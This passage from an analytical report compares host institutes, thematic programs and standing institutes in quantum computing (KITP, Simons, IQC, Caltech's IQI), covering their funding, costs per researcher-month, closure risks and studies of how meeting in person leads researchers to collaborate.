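On its website, KITP makes a much bigger claim, crediting its "1995 program" with "the proof-of-concept that a quantum computer would be more powerful" than an ordinary one.

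KITP's own list has no quantum computing program in 1995, when its programs covered subjects such as particle physics, gamma rays and plasmas. The wrong year matters little by itself, and 1995 may be when the board chose the program. But the factoring algorithm that convinced people quantum computers would be powerful dates from April 1994 at Bell Labs, 27 months before the program opened.

In *Quantum Computing*, his panel remarks of 17 December 1996, Preskill traced the interest in the field to Shor's algorithm and noted that Simon's work had prepared the way. Shor had not proved that quantum computers had an advantage, because nobody could rule out a fast factoring method for ordinary computers. Preskill also mentioned a database search method found by Lov Grover, also at Bell Labs, for which the advantage was certain though much smaller.

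Perhaps KITP means that the program showed that a quantum computer could be built in principle. Preskill told the conference that recent work on errors had considerably strengthened the case for this. But the dates of the threshold papers show that this work didn't begin in Santa Barbara. KITP still achieved a good deal for one semester. It can fairly take credit for the quantum-dot proposal, for giving others time to finish their papers, and for getting the optimists and their critics to argue face to face while the question was open.

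KITP also cites a 2007 study that ranked it first for research impact among laboratories, institutes and universities outside biomedicine. But KITP chooses many of its visitors because they are already leaders in their fields, so the ranking can't show how much a program added to what they would have achieved at home. A host that wants better evidence could ask all participants on arrival what they are working on and compare their answers with the papers they publish over the next few years.

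### The later programs

DiVincenzo and Wojciech Zurek, who had organized the 1996 conference, were among the coordinators of the 2001 program, and several people from 1996 came back. The aim of the program, KITP's *Quantum Information*, was to study how entanglement, the correlation between quantum systems that quantum computers exploit, contributes to computing power, and how decoherence and chaos damage it. The program ran from 13 August to 20 December, alongside a program on nanoscience. Emanuel Knill, who co-wrote the threshold paper, gave six talks on computing with light and simple optical components. Preskill, Knill, Richard Cleve and Michael Nielsen spoke on the opening day of the closing conference, according to KITP's *ITP Conference on Quantum Information*.

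MSRI's program the following year was meant to bring more mathematics into the field. Vazirani chaired the organizers, who included Shor and Aharonov, and MSRI named 25 other invited participants. None of the 25 were among the 36 people who gave seminars at KITP the year before. Vazirani and Aharonov spoke at both places, and others may have attended without giving a talk. Even so, the two California programs seem to have drawn largely different people, though they covered nearly the same subject. KITP's participants were mostly physicists, while MSRI's leaned towards computer science and mathematics.

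In 2009 DiVincenzo and Loss, from the Santa Barbara group, coordinated a program with Debbie Leung and Wim van Dam, who had both been on MSRI's list. KITP's *Quantum Information Science* explains that the program was meant to spread the many powerful techniques that researchers had developed but few others had yet absorbed. This description and those for 2001 and 2002 were written before the programs took place, so they are evidence of what the organizers hoped for. Crediting a program with a result would require checking papers' dates and acknowledgments, as for 1996.

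The Simons Institute's first quantum program, in the spring of 2014, was based on a mathematical link between computer science and physics. Computer scientists study *constraint satisfaction*, the question of whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Physicists who study solids and liquids look for the lowest-energy state of many interacting particles. The first problem is a special case of the second, according to Bay Area Science's *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity*, a notice for a talk during the semester. Each field therefore had methods the other might use. A survey for computer scientists, also called *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity* (2014), appeared in mid-January, too early to be a result of the semester.

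The institute returned to quantum computing with a summer program in 2018 and a full semester in spring 2020, which the pandemic interrupted. Its 2024 program ran alongside another called Error-Correcting Codes: Theory and Practice. The two were paired because quantum codes grew out of ordinary ones. Shor adapted a quantum code from the Hamming code, a standard way of protecting ordinary data, and then worked out with Rob Calderbank how to build a large class of quantum codes by combining two ordinary ones. Specialists in ordinary codes therefore already knew a good deal that was useful for quantum computers, even if they had never worked on them.

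By 2024, progress on quantum codes had given the programs a new reason to bring these specialists in. CINECA's *Workshop on Advances in Quantum Coding Theory* describes a burst of progress by physicists, computer scientists and mathematicians, including work on low-density parity-check codes, in which each check for errors involves only a few qubits, however large the code. The two programs held a joint workshop on 12–16 February, early enough for participants to spend the rest of the semester working with collaborators they met there. A later workshop at the institute, which QURECA lists for 22–26 April, covered algorithms for near-term quantum computers and ways to prove that a machine is really quantum.

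This arrangement is harder to organize than a single program, because two sets of organizers must agree on dates and the host must find room for both. But it lets specialists in coding come for a program in their own subject without first deciding that they want to work on quantum computers. KITP had a similar experience in 2004 with programs on ultracold atoms and on electrons in solids. It reports that it deliberately paired the two communities, which had had little connection, and that the benefit was larger than anyone expected. KITP's account of 1995 is a reason to treat its account of 2004 with some caution.

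The series was still going in 2026. KITP's *Beyond Gate-Based Quantum Computing* records a conference on 4–7 May about what quantum machines that don't yet have full error correction can do better than ordinary computers. KITP also lists a recent conference, apparently from after March 2025, on understanding matter made of many particles by using the theory of quantum error correction, which physicists first needed to protect computers.

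### How programs go wrong

The most familiar failure is that senior people come only for the workshops. The program then has a distinguished list of participants, but its research fellows spend the weeks between workshops with only each other. You can't see this from a count of participants. KITP prefers to count visitor days, which is better, but it points out that 23,500 days could mean about 230 visits of 100 days or 2,300 visits of ten. A funder should ask for the median stay of the senior participants and how many of them were there in a week without a workshop.

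Senior researchers often want to stay longer but can't. Experimentalists have laboratories to run, and KITP acknowledges that some theorists cannot take long leaves. Working spouses, children and teaching also make long stays harder. Conferences and recorded talks keep these people informed, but a four-day conference is rarely long enough to start a project with a stranger. The Simons Institute's new short intensive program may suit them better. If everyone comes for the same month, every pair of participants overlaps, which doesn't happen when people scatter visits of about that length over a semester. The drawback is that nobody has time to try a second idea if the first one fails.

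Organizers also tend to invite people they know, because they can judge those people's work and friends are more likely to accept. The signs are many participants who have already written papers with an organizer, or the same names returning every few years. Some names did recur in the quantum programs. DiVincenzo helped to run the programs or conferences of 1996, 2001 and 2009, and Zurek those of 1996 and 2001. Some continuity is useful, and the 1996 program did bring in Loss. But the separate guest lists of 2001 and 2002 suggest that two sets of organizers can easily each invite only their own half of a field. Open applications help, provided the organizers haven't promised all the places beforehand. A board could also require at least one organizer to come from the discipline that the program is meant to attract.

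A program can be late. The NIST workshop came four months after Shor's discovery, and the Santa Barbara program came 27 months after it. That delay was acceptable in quantum computing because the field's main problems in 1996 would remain open for years. In a subject that changes faster, organizers would do better to propose a broad question and leave the workshop topics open until a few months before the program starts.

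The worst outcome is that everyone enjoys the semester and nothing follows. Before the 2014 program, Alistair Sinclair, then the Simons Institute's associate director, told the Simons Foundation that the institute hoped the interactions would "persist beyond these semester-long programs". Papers finished during a program are a poor sign of this, because many participants will have started the work before they arrived. A better sign is that people who had never written together start a paper there and are still working on its subject some years later. If hardly anyone has a joint draft by the time of the reunion, or few people attend it, the organizers can be fairly sure that the program had little lasting effect.

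## Building a standing institute, paying for it and deciding how long it lasts

After a semester program, researchers usually have to finish any promising work back home, alongside their regular jobs. A standing institute can pay them to continue for years and give them students and laboratories, but founding one is slow and expensive. Two leading quantum computing institutes opened about two years apart and started with different resources. The Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC) at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, had a rich donor who wanted a world center for the subject. The Institute for Quantum Information (IQI) at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had a modest federal grant and professors who already worked there.

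### Money and a home

Founders first need money that will last longer than an ordinary research grant, because few people will leave a secure job for an institute that might close soon after they arrive. In 2000 Mike Lazaridis, who had made a fortune from the BlackBerry, pledged 100 million Canadian dollars (C$), about a third of that fortune, to found the Perimeter Institute, an independent institute for theoretical physics in Waterloo. A year later he persuaded the University of Waterloo to set up the Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC). According to *Timeline*, a history from his own investment firm, Quantum Valley Investments, he and Ophelia Lazaridis gave IQC C$3 million when it opened in 2002 and C$30.3 million in 2004. Other funders added two dollars for each of theirs, which brought the total to C$100 million.

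In 2008 IQC began a C$300 million expansion, to which the ministry Industry Canada contributed C$50 million. The budget was C$80 million for a building, C$20 million for equipment, up to C$100 million for staff and programs, and C$100 million for an endowment to fund future running costs (Industry Canada, 2013).

Even an endowment of that size doesn't go far. If an institute spends 4 percent a year, a common rate for preserving the fund's value, C$100 million yields C$4 million. But IQC secured about C$30.5 million a year between 2014 and 2020, by the figures in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021). To produce that much, the endowment would have to be

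C$30.5 million ÷ 0.04 ≈ C$760 million

So IQC has had to keep raising money. After the five-year grant of 2009, the federal government renewed its support for three years, then two, then three, and in 2022 for another two. An endowment is more useful for a narrower purpose. KITP, for instance, is building endowments to permanently fund its postdoc and graduate fellow positions.

IQI began with much less. The NSF gave it $5 million over five years from September 2000, according to the award record on Grantome. Its founders, John Preskill and the experimental physicist Jeff Kimble, had proposed an institute for both theory and experiment, but it started with theory only. It also had no rooms of its own, and Preskill recalled in an interview with Caltech that the head of the engineering division lent it space, which it used until a new building opened in 2009.

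Founders also have to decide whether the institute will belong to a university. Lazaridis paid for one institute of each kind in Waterloo, the independent Perimeter and the university-based IQC. Perimeter's researchers do little teaching and don't have to write grant proposals, which helps it recruit. But most Canadian research grants are for universities. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada found that Perimeter's researchers could use only one of the main science funder's programs, and only through posts they held at universities. The money went to those universities and could not pay postdocs, who made up 60 percent of Perimeter's resident researchers. These grants brought in C$2 million from 2015 to 2019, while IQC, applying through its university, won C$76.3 million in a single federal competition.

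A university can also award degrees. IQC's graduate students take its courses in quantum information while meeting the requirements of their home faculty. In return, IQC gives up some control over hiring. Its professors hold their posts in university departments, which decide on promotion and tenure, and IQC's director can only advise. A good candidate whose work falls between physics and computer science may therefore need a department willing to take a risk.

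### A director and the first appointments

The university recruited IQC's founding director, Raymond Laflamme, from Los Alamos National Laboratory. He was a co-author of the 1996 paper on the accuracy threshold. A few years later IQC divided the director's job. Research Money's *Fransen leaving Industry Canada to head Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing* reports that David Fransen, from the federal ministry, took over administration, fundraising and dealings with government, while Laflamme kept "the vision and the science". A field short of senior researchers should probably divide the job from the start, because otherwise one of them becomes a full-time administrator.

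Caltech didn't have to recruit a director. Preskill had arrived in 1983 as a particle physicist and switched to quantum information in the mid-1990s, after Shor's algorithm. According to Shamout's *Quantum's Hub*, Preskill and Kimble used a military research grant in the late 1990s to bring in Alexei Kitaev, another discoverer of the threshold, as a visitor for a year. Kitaev later became a professor at Caltech. A year's visit gives both sides time to find out whether they suit each other before the university commits a permanent post.

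Permanent appointments were the slowest part of building IQC. A gift of C$17 million in 2005 was supposed to let it grow to 30 faculty members, but it passed that number only in the late 2010s. The two government evaluations give these figures:

| Year | Faculty | Postdocs | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 18 | 20 | 48 |
| 2012–13 | 17 | 40 | 96 |
| 2013–14 | 20 | 46 | 104 |
| 2014–15 | 23 | 46 | 126 |
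| 2019–20 | 32 | 65 | 203 |

The flat years came during the C$300 million expansion, so lack of money doesn't explain them. People interviewed for Industry Canada said that competition for researchers was extremely strong and that IQC was right to put quality before numbers. IQC's new laboratories also didn't open until September 2012, and hiring picked up afterwards. By 2020 IQC was aiming for 39 faculty members by 2023. It hired only one in 2023–24, according to the Institute for Quantum Computing's *Annual Report* (2024).

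Caltech's growth came late too. In 2011 IQI won a larger NSF award, which Fesenmaier, writing for Caltech, puts at $12.6 million, and became the Institute for Quantum Information and Matter, with experiments as well as theory. Preskill says that many of Caltech's current quantum science professors arrived from 2012 onwards, and that having a visible center helped to attract them. Federal money didn't pay for their posts directly. Both institutes took more than ten years to assemble a large permanent faculty, even in a field that governments and companies were eager to support.

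### Postdocs, students and laboratories

Junior researchers are much easier to add than faculty. IQC had 3.8 postdocs and graduate students for each faculty member in 2009–10 and 8.4 ten years later. Nothing in the evaluations shows whether supervision suffered. A PhD student needs the same supervisor for several years, so a semester program can only host students who already have a supervisor elsewhere.

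IQI chose to put most of its effort into postdocs. In an account published by Caltech, Preskill says he wanted to hire the best young scientists and "give them a lot of freedom". In the six years to August 2014, IQI appointed 25 postdocs for terms of one to three years, and 13 of them went straight from Caltech to faculty jobs. It also invited nearly 200 visitors in the same period, who typically stayed for a week or more. Dave Bacon, an early postdoc, told an interviewer that "all of quantum computing was flowing through that place".

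A standing institute can also bring in visiting scientists, as a host institute does. Perimeter receives about 1,000 a year, the same number of participants that KITP used to report, although most of Perimeter's visitors probably stay for less time.

The need for laboratories is the clearest reason to make an institute permanent. IQC's main building protects experiments from vibration, temperature changes and stray electromagnetic fields. It also has a cleanroom where researchers make their own devices, which lets them control every step and get more consistent results. In 2019–20, researchers from 59 groups across Canada used the university's fabrication facility, which IQC helps to fund. The building opened in 2012, seven years after the first money for it came in and five years after the university broke ground.

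Some projects need a standing institute even more than they need equipment. IQC's researchers want to send encryption keys by satellite, using single particles of light that reveal any attempt to intercept them. By 2013 they were working on this with COM DEV, a maker of space hardware. In 2017–18 they showed that a ground station could transmit a key to a receiver on a moving aircraft. In 2019 the Canadian Space Agency gave Honeywell a C$30 million contract to design and build the satellite, and expected to launch it in 2022. IQC's researchers were still describing the mission at conferences in 2023. The people involved needed employers who would let them work on one problem for over a decade. KITP could not have hosted such a project, though it could have hosted a useful meeting about it.

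### Reviews that change little

IQC has plenty of oversight. A committee of seven outside scientists advises it every year, a board meets twice a year, and the government evaluates its grants. Researchers also have to renew their institute membership every five years, separately from their university jobs.

It is less clear that these reviews could stop something that wasn't working. In 2013 Industry Canada found no major problems and made no recommendations, although the number of faculty had barely changed in four years and was 13 short of the goal. The 2021 evaluation of IQC and Perimeter made two recommendations, both about what the ministry should monitor. Its evaluators acknowledged that many interviewees ran the institutes or benefited from them. They tried to correct for this by checking each finding against other evidence, but much of that evidence, including staff surveys and performance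 data, also came from the institutes.

These reviews were mainly meant to establish whether public money was well spent, and both institutes may have been doing well. A founder who wants a review that could lead to the institute's closure has to plan for it at the start. The reviewers should include scientists from outside the field and should know beforehand what results would count as failure.

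### Microsoft's group next door to KITP

Researchers can also get some of the benefits of both forms by putting a permanent group beside a host institute. The mathematician Michael Freedman, who had won the Fields Medal for work in topology, gave a talk at Microsoft in 1997. Afterwards Nathan Myhrvold, then at the company, offered him a job with the freedom to work on almost anything. Freedman had thought since the late 1980s that topology might be useful for computing, and he assembled a small group of mathematicians and physicists at Microsoft to pursue the idea. The group became known as Station Q.

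Station Q moved to Santa Barbara in the mid-2000s. KITP (2006) reported that the group was working at KITP until its permanent offices in the building next door were ready. Freedman wanted to be in KITP or "an easy stone's throw away", because its programs brought in "everyone I would ever want to talk to". That spring KITP ran a program on topological phases and quantum computing, which was Station Q's subject.

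Microsoft paid the group's salaries and KITP supplied a changing series of experts. This especially suits a small group, because it doesn't have to employ a specialist in every technique it might need. Somebody next door will also continue with the subject after a program ends. Freedman was talking to KITP's own newsletter, so some of the praise may be politeness, but Microsoft did move the group there, which is stronger evidence than praise.

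A company group has a different weakness because it depends on the company's continued interest. Station Q survived Myhrvold's departure from Microsoft, and the company was still working on topological quantum computing in 2025, but other groups might not survive a similar departure.

### What a month of research costs

To compare these forms, we can divide what each spends by the number of *researcher-months* it provides, where one researcher-month is one researcher present for one month. KITP's 23,500 visitor days a year, or about 64 people at a time, convert to

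23,500 ÷ 365 × 12 ≈ 773 researcher-months a year

KITP's current five-year NSF grant began in August 2023. According to HigherGov, the NSF first committed $2.5 million and has since raised the total to $10.1 million, apparently in four yearly installments of about $2.5 million. Each installment works out to $3,300 per researcher-month, but this estimate excludes KITP's other funders and divides recent funding by older attendance figures.

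The Simons Institute's founding grant of $6 million a year gives a better idea of a host institute's full budget. It comes to $8,300 per researcher-month if the planned sixty scientists are present all year, or $11,100 if they are present for only nine months.

IQI's third NSF award was $3.84 million over six years. If its 25 postdocs stayed an average of two years, they provided 600 researcher-months at about $6,400 each. Perimeter received C$20 million a year from the federal and provincial governments, and its 84 postdocs in 2019–20 imply about 140 resident researchers, excluding students. For IQC, the table uses the average of its staff numbers in 2014–15 and 2019–20. The table converts Canadian dollars at 77 US cents, roughly the rate at the time, and doesn't adjust for inflation.

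| Institute | Yearly funding counted | Researchers present | US dollars per researcher-month | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITP | $2.5 million, NSF only | 64 | 3,300 | Visitors' salaries; costs met by other funders |
| Simons Institute | $6 million | 60 | 8,300 | Most visitors' salaries; the building |
| IQI, 2008–14 | $0.64 million, NSF only | About 8 postdocs | 6,400 | Professors' salaries; costs met by other grants |
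| Perimeter | C$20 million, public money only | About 140 | 9,200 | Costs met by private donors |
| IQC, without students | C$30.5 million | 83 | 23,600 | Probably part of professors' salaries |
| IQC, with students | C$30.5 million | 248 | 7,900 | Probably part of professors' salaries |

These figures are rough. IQC's figure is based on funding secured, not money spent, and some of that funding was for later years. It also includes laboratories, which the Simons Institute doesn't need. Counting students as researchers cuts IQC's cost per researcher by two-thirds, so anyone quoting a per-researcher cost should say who was counted.

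The largest difference is in salaries. A host institute helps visiting professors with housing and travel, but their universities go on paying them. Suppose that a visiting professor's salary and benefits cost $15,000 a month. At the Simons Institute, up to 20 of the 60 scientists would be on its own payroll (16 fellows and 4 permanent scientists), leaving 40 whose universities pay them. Averaged over all 60, that adds

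(40 ÷ 60) × $15,000 = $10,000

and brings the total to about $18,300 per researcher-month. A host institute is a bargain for its funder largely because universities bear more than half of the cost. The bargain disappears when the people it wants have no university to pay them on leave, which is true of researchers at small nonprofits and of most people in companies.

Funders should also consider the smallest amount they can usefully spend. The Simons Institute runs two programs each semester, so its original budget works out at roughly $1.5 million per program if we ignore the summer. IQI started with $1 million a year, less than the cost of one such program, because Caltech already employed the professors and eventually found them rooms. Other donors have recently used the same method. Physics World's *Leinweber Foundation ploughs $90m into US theoretical physics* reports on gifts to five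 American institutions to create theory institutes. The money goes to graduate students, postdocs and fellows, and the University of Chicago's share is $18.4 million.

If a field already has a few good professors in one place, the cheapest way to start a standing institute is therefore to add postdocs and visitors around them. IQC's approach costs far more, but it can create a center where none existed.

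### How institutes close

When a thematic program ends or a host institute closes, most of the visiting researchers still have jobs at their home institutions. It is more serious when a standing institute closes, because its researchers may lose their salaries, their students' places and their laboratories at once.

The Institute for Mathematics and its Applications, a host institute that opened in Minneapolis in 1982, lost its core funding from the NSF. The NSF awards this funding in regular competitions, and past success doesn't guarantee another award. It also no longer supports institutes for mathematical biology in Ohio and for statistics in North Carolina, and it now supports a new one in Pittsburgh for computer-aided reasoning. From the NSF's point of view, this is how the system should work, since money moves to newer subjects. But a field that depended on one of the older institutes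 loses a meeting place, for reasons that may have little to do with the field.

In the summer of 2025 the federal government suspended hundreds of research grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, after accusing the university of tolerating antisemitism, among other things. The suspension cut off the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, a host institute on the campus, although the accusations were not about its research. In August a federal judge ordered the NSF to restore its grants. A reserve of a year's expenses lets an institute wait for such a ruling, when it might otherwise have to dismiss people first.

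Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is the closest of these cases to AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large-scale risks to humanity, including those from AI, and it employed several people who became prominent in the field. By the institute's own account, its relations with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, steadily worsened. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. The faculty may have had reasons that the institute didn't accept. But if the institute's account is broadly right, it failed because it didn't control its own appointments, and more donations would not have saved it.

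Independence would have protected the institutes in Oxford and Los Angeles from trouble with their hosts. But it cost Perimeter grants, and an independent institute still depends on its donors. Founders who choose a university can reduce the risk of such trouble by agreeing in writing, before any money changes hands, on who may approve hiring and fundraising and how much notice the university must give before closing the institute. They can also keep part of the endowment outside the university, so the institute could take it elsewhere.

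An institute can end without having failed. IQI stopped being a separate institute in 2011, when Caltech combined its money with the new award and a gift from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. Its people continued working on the same subject in the larger institute.

### Whether to set an end date

Some founders may prefer to choose the closing date themselves, as in the fixed-term institute that the National Research Council proposed in 1999. The main reason is to prevent *drift*, in which an institute keeps working on a subject because its staff know it, even after better problems have appeared elsewhere. Ordinary reviews don't reliably prevent this, because the people who know the institute best are usually the ones who want it to continue. With a fixed date, nobody has to recommend closing the institute. Researchers also have a reason to finish their work, and the funder can move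 the money to another field without a dispute.

A fixed closing date causes problems long before it arrives. If a PhD takes five years, a ten-year institute can't safely admit students after its fifth year unless another department will take over their supervision. Staff will start looking for jobs a year or two before the end, and the best of them will probably find jobs first. Ten years may also be too short for an institute that needs new buildings. A ten-year limit would have closed IQC in November 2012, two months after its main laboratories opened, when it had 17 of the 33 faculty members it wanted. A theory institute can do more in that time. By about IQI's eighth year, 16 of its postdocs had gone on to faculty jobs or equivalent posts.

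How much an end date deters people depends on what they would give up to join. Postdocs expect short contracts, and IQI attracted excellent ones with terms of one to three years. Tenured professors on leave have jobs to return to. The people most likely to refuse are established researchers who would have to resign from a secure post, and experimentalists who would spend several of the ten years building a laboratory. These are often the people a new field most wants. This is an inference from their circumstances, since neither Waterloo nor Caltech tried a fixed closing date.

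IQC's rules suggest a way around the problem. Its professors belong to university departments and hold their institute membership for five years at a time. If the institute closed, they would lose its funding and community but would still be professors. A founder can therefore set an end date for the institute without ending its senior researchers' jobs, if a university agrees at the outset to keep them. The university will want something in return, perhaps several years of salary for each post or an endowed chair. Independent institutes can't offer this job security by themselves, so they would have to promise long severance pay or arrange joint appointments, as Perimeter does with Waterloo.

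The NSF uses a milder form of end date for its Physics Frontiers Centers, which include Caltech's enlarged institute. The centers receive awards for a fixed period and can apply for more. In one round described by the American Institute of Physics, three existing centers won between $13.8 million and $25.2 million each, and Chicago received $15.5 million for a new one meant to establish a physics of living matter. Caltech's renewal was for six years. Renewable awards are less frightening to recruits than a final closing date, and weak centers can still lose their funding. But professors have to spend time on applications, and a center that keeps winning can continue for decades without a clear direction.

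For a theory institute in a young field, a ten-year term with a decision on renewal in the seventh year seems a reasonable compromise. At the start, the funder would set aside enough money for the last three years, so that staff and students had time to finish or move whatever the decision. The institute would close unless outside reviewers made a case for continuing, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want more money. If the work needs large laboratories, the term should start when they open, or the founders should plan for a permanent institute and accept the risk of drift.

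## Getting researchers to work together

Researchers who could help each other often never work together, because finding a good partner takes a lot of time and effort, which economists call a *search cost*. A scientist has to learn what the other person can do, what they want to work on next, whether they have time, and whether the two of them get along. Scientists can learn little of this from published papers, which describe finished work. Search costs are one likely reason scientists mostly work with people at their own institution or people they have written with before.

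Even a short meeting lowers search costs, because a few minutes' conversation can show whether a longer one would be worthwhile. Two people from different disciplines must then learn enough of each other's methods to divide up a problem and notice each other's mistakes, which is easier if they can talk every day. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, calls the costs of doing the joint work *execution costs* and suggests a way to tell whether search or execution is the bigger obstacle. After people who have met separate, they should keep working together if the main obstacle is search, but their joint work should decline if it is execution.

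The best evidence on whether meeting leads researchers to collaborate comes from cases where something other than their own choice, such as a lottery or a hurricane, determined who met. Comparing people who share a building with people who don't isn't enough. On the Jussieu science campus in Paris, labs in the same building were once 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as labs in different buildings, but some of them had probably chosen neighbors they already wanted to work with.

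### What a short meeting does

In early 2012 Harvard Medical School offered $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of imaging technologies such as MRI. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly divided the 402 participants among rooms of about 30 to 40 people for 90 minutes. Half of the people in each room stood beside posters about their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. People who had been in different rooms therefore had much the same written information about each other as people who had shared a room, but most of them had not talked to each other.

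Of the pairs who came on the same evening but sat in different rooms, 0.16 percent applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28 percent of pairs in the same room, a rate 75 percent higher. That is a large effect for an hour and a half, about a third as large as the effect of working in the same hospital. But the result depends on very few pairs: 19 from the same room applied together, when about 11 would have done so at the lower rate. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to more than a doubling.

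It probably also helped that every application needed at least two applicants, so some people came to the events looking for a partner. Even so, two-thirds of the applications included only one attendee, which means most applicants found their partners elsewhere. An application submitted five weeks later is also only the start of a collaboration.

*Lost in the Storm* reports a test with a longer follow-up. The American Political Science Association was due to meet in New Orleans on 30 August 2012, but cancelled less than 48 hours beforehand because of Hurricane Isaac. It had already published the program, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin knew who would have been there. They compared these people with participants in the association's three previous meetings and in a similar spring conference that took place every year. To concentrate on new work, they excluded pairs who were presenting a paper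 together.

Across all these conferences, 15.6 percent of participants later wrote something with another participant. The cancellation lowered a person's chance of doing so by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 percent. A simple count of pairs gives a loss of 76 collaborations from a meeting of about 4,200 people. The lost collaborations were mainly between people at different institutions. The study found no clear change for colleagues at the same institution, who could meet anyway.

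It also found no clear change in how many papers people published. Those who missed the meeting seem to have written with others instead, although the numbers are too uncertain to be sure. A conference may affect whom people work with more than how much they produce. It could still be worth paying for when someone is building a new field, because a paper a newcomer writes with a specialist in the field helps the field more than one written with an old colleague.

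The cancelled meeting was also a job fair, so the loss of job interviews may explain some of the lost collaborations. Campos and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found little. Their list of participants also included co-authors who had never planned to travel, so the real effect of attending may be larger than 16 percent.

### What the Harvard figures imply for a semester

A semester program brings together fewer people for much longer. Suppose it has 60 residents. Each could work with any of the other 59, and counting each pair once gives

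60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs

At the two Harvard rates, the number of collaborations would be

without a shared session: 1,770 × 0.0016 ≈ 2.8

with a shared session: 1,770 × 0.0028 ≈ 5.0

So the sessions would add about two. This estimate shows how rare collaborations are, but it is a poor forecast for a real program.

One problem is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. With 120 residents there would be 7,140 pairs, and the higher rate would predict 20 collaborations. Each resident would have twice as many partners as before but no more time to work with them. It may be better to base the estimate on the number of people. The Harvard sessions added about 8 pairs among 402 participants, and the political scientists lost 76 pairs among about 4,200. Both are roughly one pair for every 50 to 55 people, although one meeting was ten times as large as the other. The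 close match may be partly luck, because the Harvard estimate is so uncertain. At that rate, 60 residents would gain about one collaboration, not two.

A semester-long program should raise that number, since residents can talk for months and attend one another's seminars. Nobody has measured by how much, because nobody has randomly assigned theorists to semester programs. Organizers also choose people with related interests, many of whom already know each other. This probably leads to more joint papers, but fewer of them are a result of the program.

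Other differences lower the forecast. The Harvard researchers had a deadline and a rule that required a partner, and theorists at a program usually have neither. The calculation also assumes that all 60 people are there at the same time. If they stayed only as long as KITP's average visitor, on dates they chose themselves, about 55 percent of pairs would overlap, or roughly 970 instead of 1,770.

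### Neighbors for years

In 1996 France banned asbestos from public buildings, and the Jussieu campus was full of it. From 1997 an outside agency moved the university's labs in five waves so that workers could remove the asbestos. Labs often had to move at short notice and had little influence over where they went. Catalini used 39,527 papers to study 383 pairs of labs that ended up in the same building and 248 pairs that the moves separated.

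The new neighbors became 3.5 times more likely to write papers together. Any two labs on the campus rarely collaborate, so this meant about 1.5 more collaborating pairs each year for every 100 pairs of new neighbors. The increase appeared only two years or more after a move, at least a year and a half after a semester program would have ended.

Separation caused no clear drop in joint work, as we would expect if the main obstacle is finding a partner. Clancy, in a review of such studies for the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, similarly concludes that being in the same place matters a great deal for starting and strengthening a working relationship, but much less for keeping it going. This is encouraging for temporary programs, whose participants always separate.

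But distance did have some effect. The estimate for separated labs is too imprecise to rule out a modest decline in collaboration, and labs that worked on similar subjects seemed to collaborate less once they were apart. Separated labs also gradually began to cite different literature. Among pairs that wrote together, new neighbors were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter for citations, while separated labs became less likely to do so. So the partnerships mostly survived separation, but the best work seems to have needed closer contact.

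Part of the new work between neighbors also replaced work with labs elsewhere on campus. While a lab was away from its original building, the share of its on-campus joint work done with labs in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share done with labs elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. Labs did more of their work alone. An institute that chooses its own people might do better, since the agency in Paris placed labs wherever there was room.

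### Whom to bring together

The findings seem to conflict on whether to invite people with similar or different interests. Among pairs who applied together at Harvard, 11 of the 19 from the same room worked in the same clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 from different rooms. Political scientists were roughly half as likely to write with someone on the same conference theme when their meeting was cancelled, though the drop was smaller and less certain among people who would definitely have attended. In Paris, by contrast, the benefit was clearest for labs that had previously cited little of the same literature.

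The likely explanation is that two cancer specialists can agree on a grant application within five weeks, but a chemist and a computer scientist may need years to find a problem that interests them both. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, found some support for this when they followed the Harvard participants' publications for six years. Electronic badges had recorded who talked to whom at the events. Shared knowledge mattered more for the collaborations that formed soon after the events than for those that formed later.

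Having too much in common could be a disadvantage in the long run. Lane and colleagues estimated that talking led to 1.2 more joint papers for people with some shared interests, but about one fewer for people from the same field. People from the same field who had talked also cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as competitors. The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, and the figure of 1.2 papers is hard to take literally because only 19 pairs from the same room had applied for a grant together.

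A short meeting seems to suit people who already share a subject, while people from distant fields need longer. Vaughan Jones's encounter with topologists at MSRI's paired programs shows what researchers from distant fields can produce together. Jones worked on operator algebras, which have roots in the mathematics of quantum mechanics, while the topologists were interested in *knot invariants*, quantities that stay the same however you bend or stretch a knot. If an invariant has different values for two knots, they can't be the same knot.

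According to the National Research Council, these conversations led Jones to notice that a series of equations resembled the rules of the *braid group*, which describes the ways of weaving strands around one another. Joining the ends of a braid makes a knot, so the resemblance connected operator algebras to knots. It gave Jones a new knot invariant that was more useful than the classical one, and later led to connections with algebraic K-theory. Few people working on operator algebras or knots would have had a reason to search the other field's journals for such a connection.

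The council's committee wrote its account more than ten years later and gave no exact dates. Mathematicians usually trace the discovery to conversations that Jones had with the topologist Joan Birman at Columbia University in 1984, so MSRI may have done more to develop and spread the idea than to start it. In both versions, someone had to explain a problem in person to someone from another field. We also don't know how many other pairings of programs led to nothing, because nobody writes histories of them.

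Visitors to the institutes told the same committee why a conference had not been enough for them. One, who had spent a semester at MSRI, wrote, "I needed the continuing contact over a period of time". Another, who had organized a year's program at the Institute for Mathematics and Its Applications, thought many of the joint papers would not have been written without it. The committee published a selection of the replies, and people who had enjoyed their stay were probably more likely to write. But their explanation fits the slow start in Paris.

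### Meeting again

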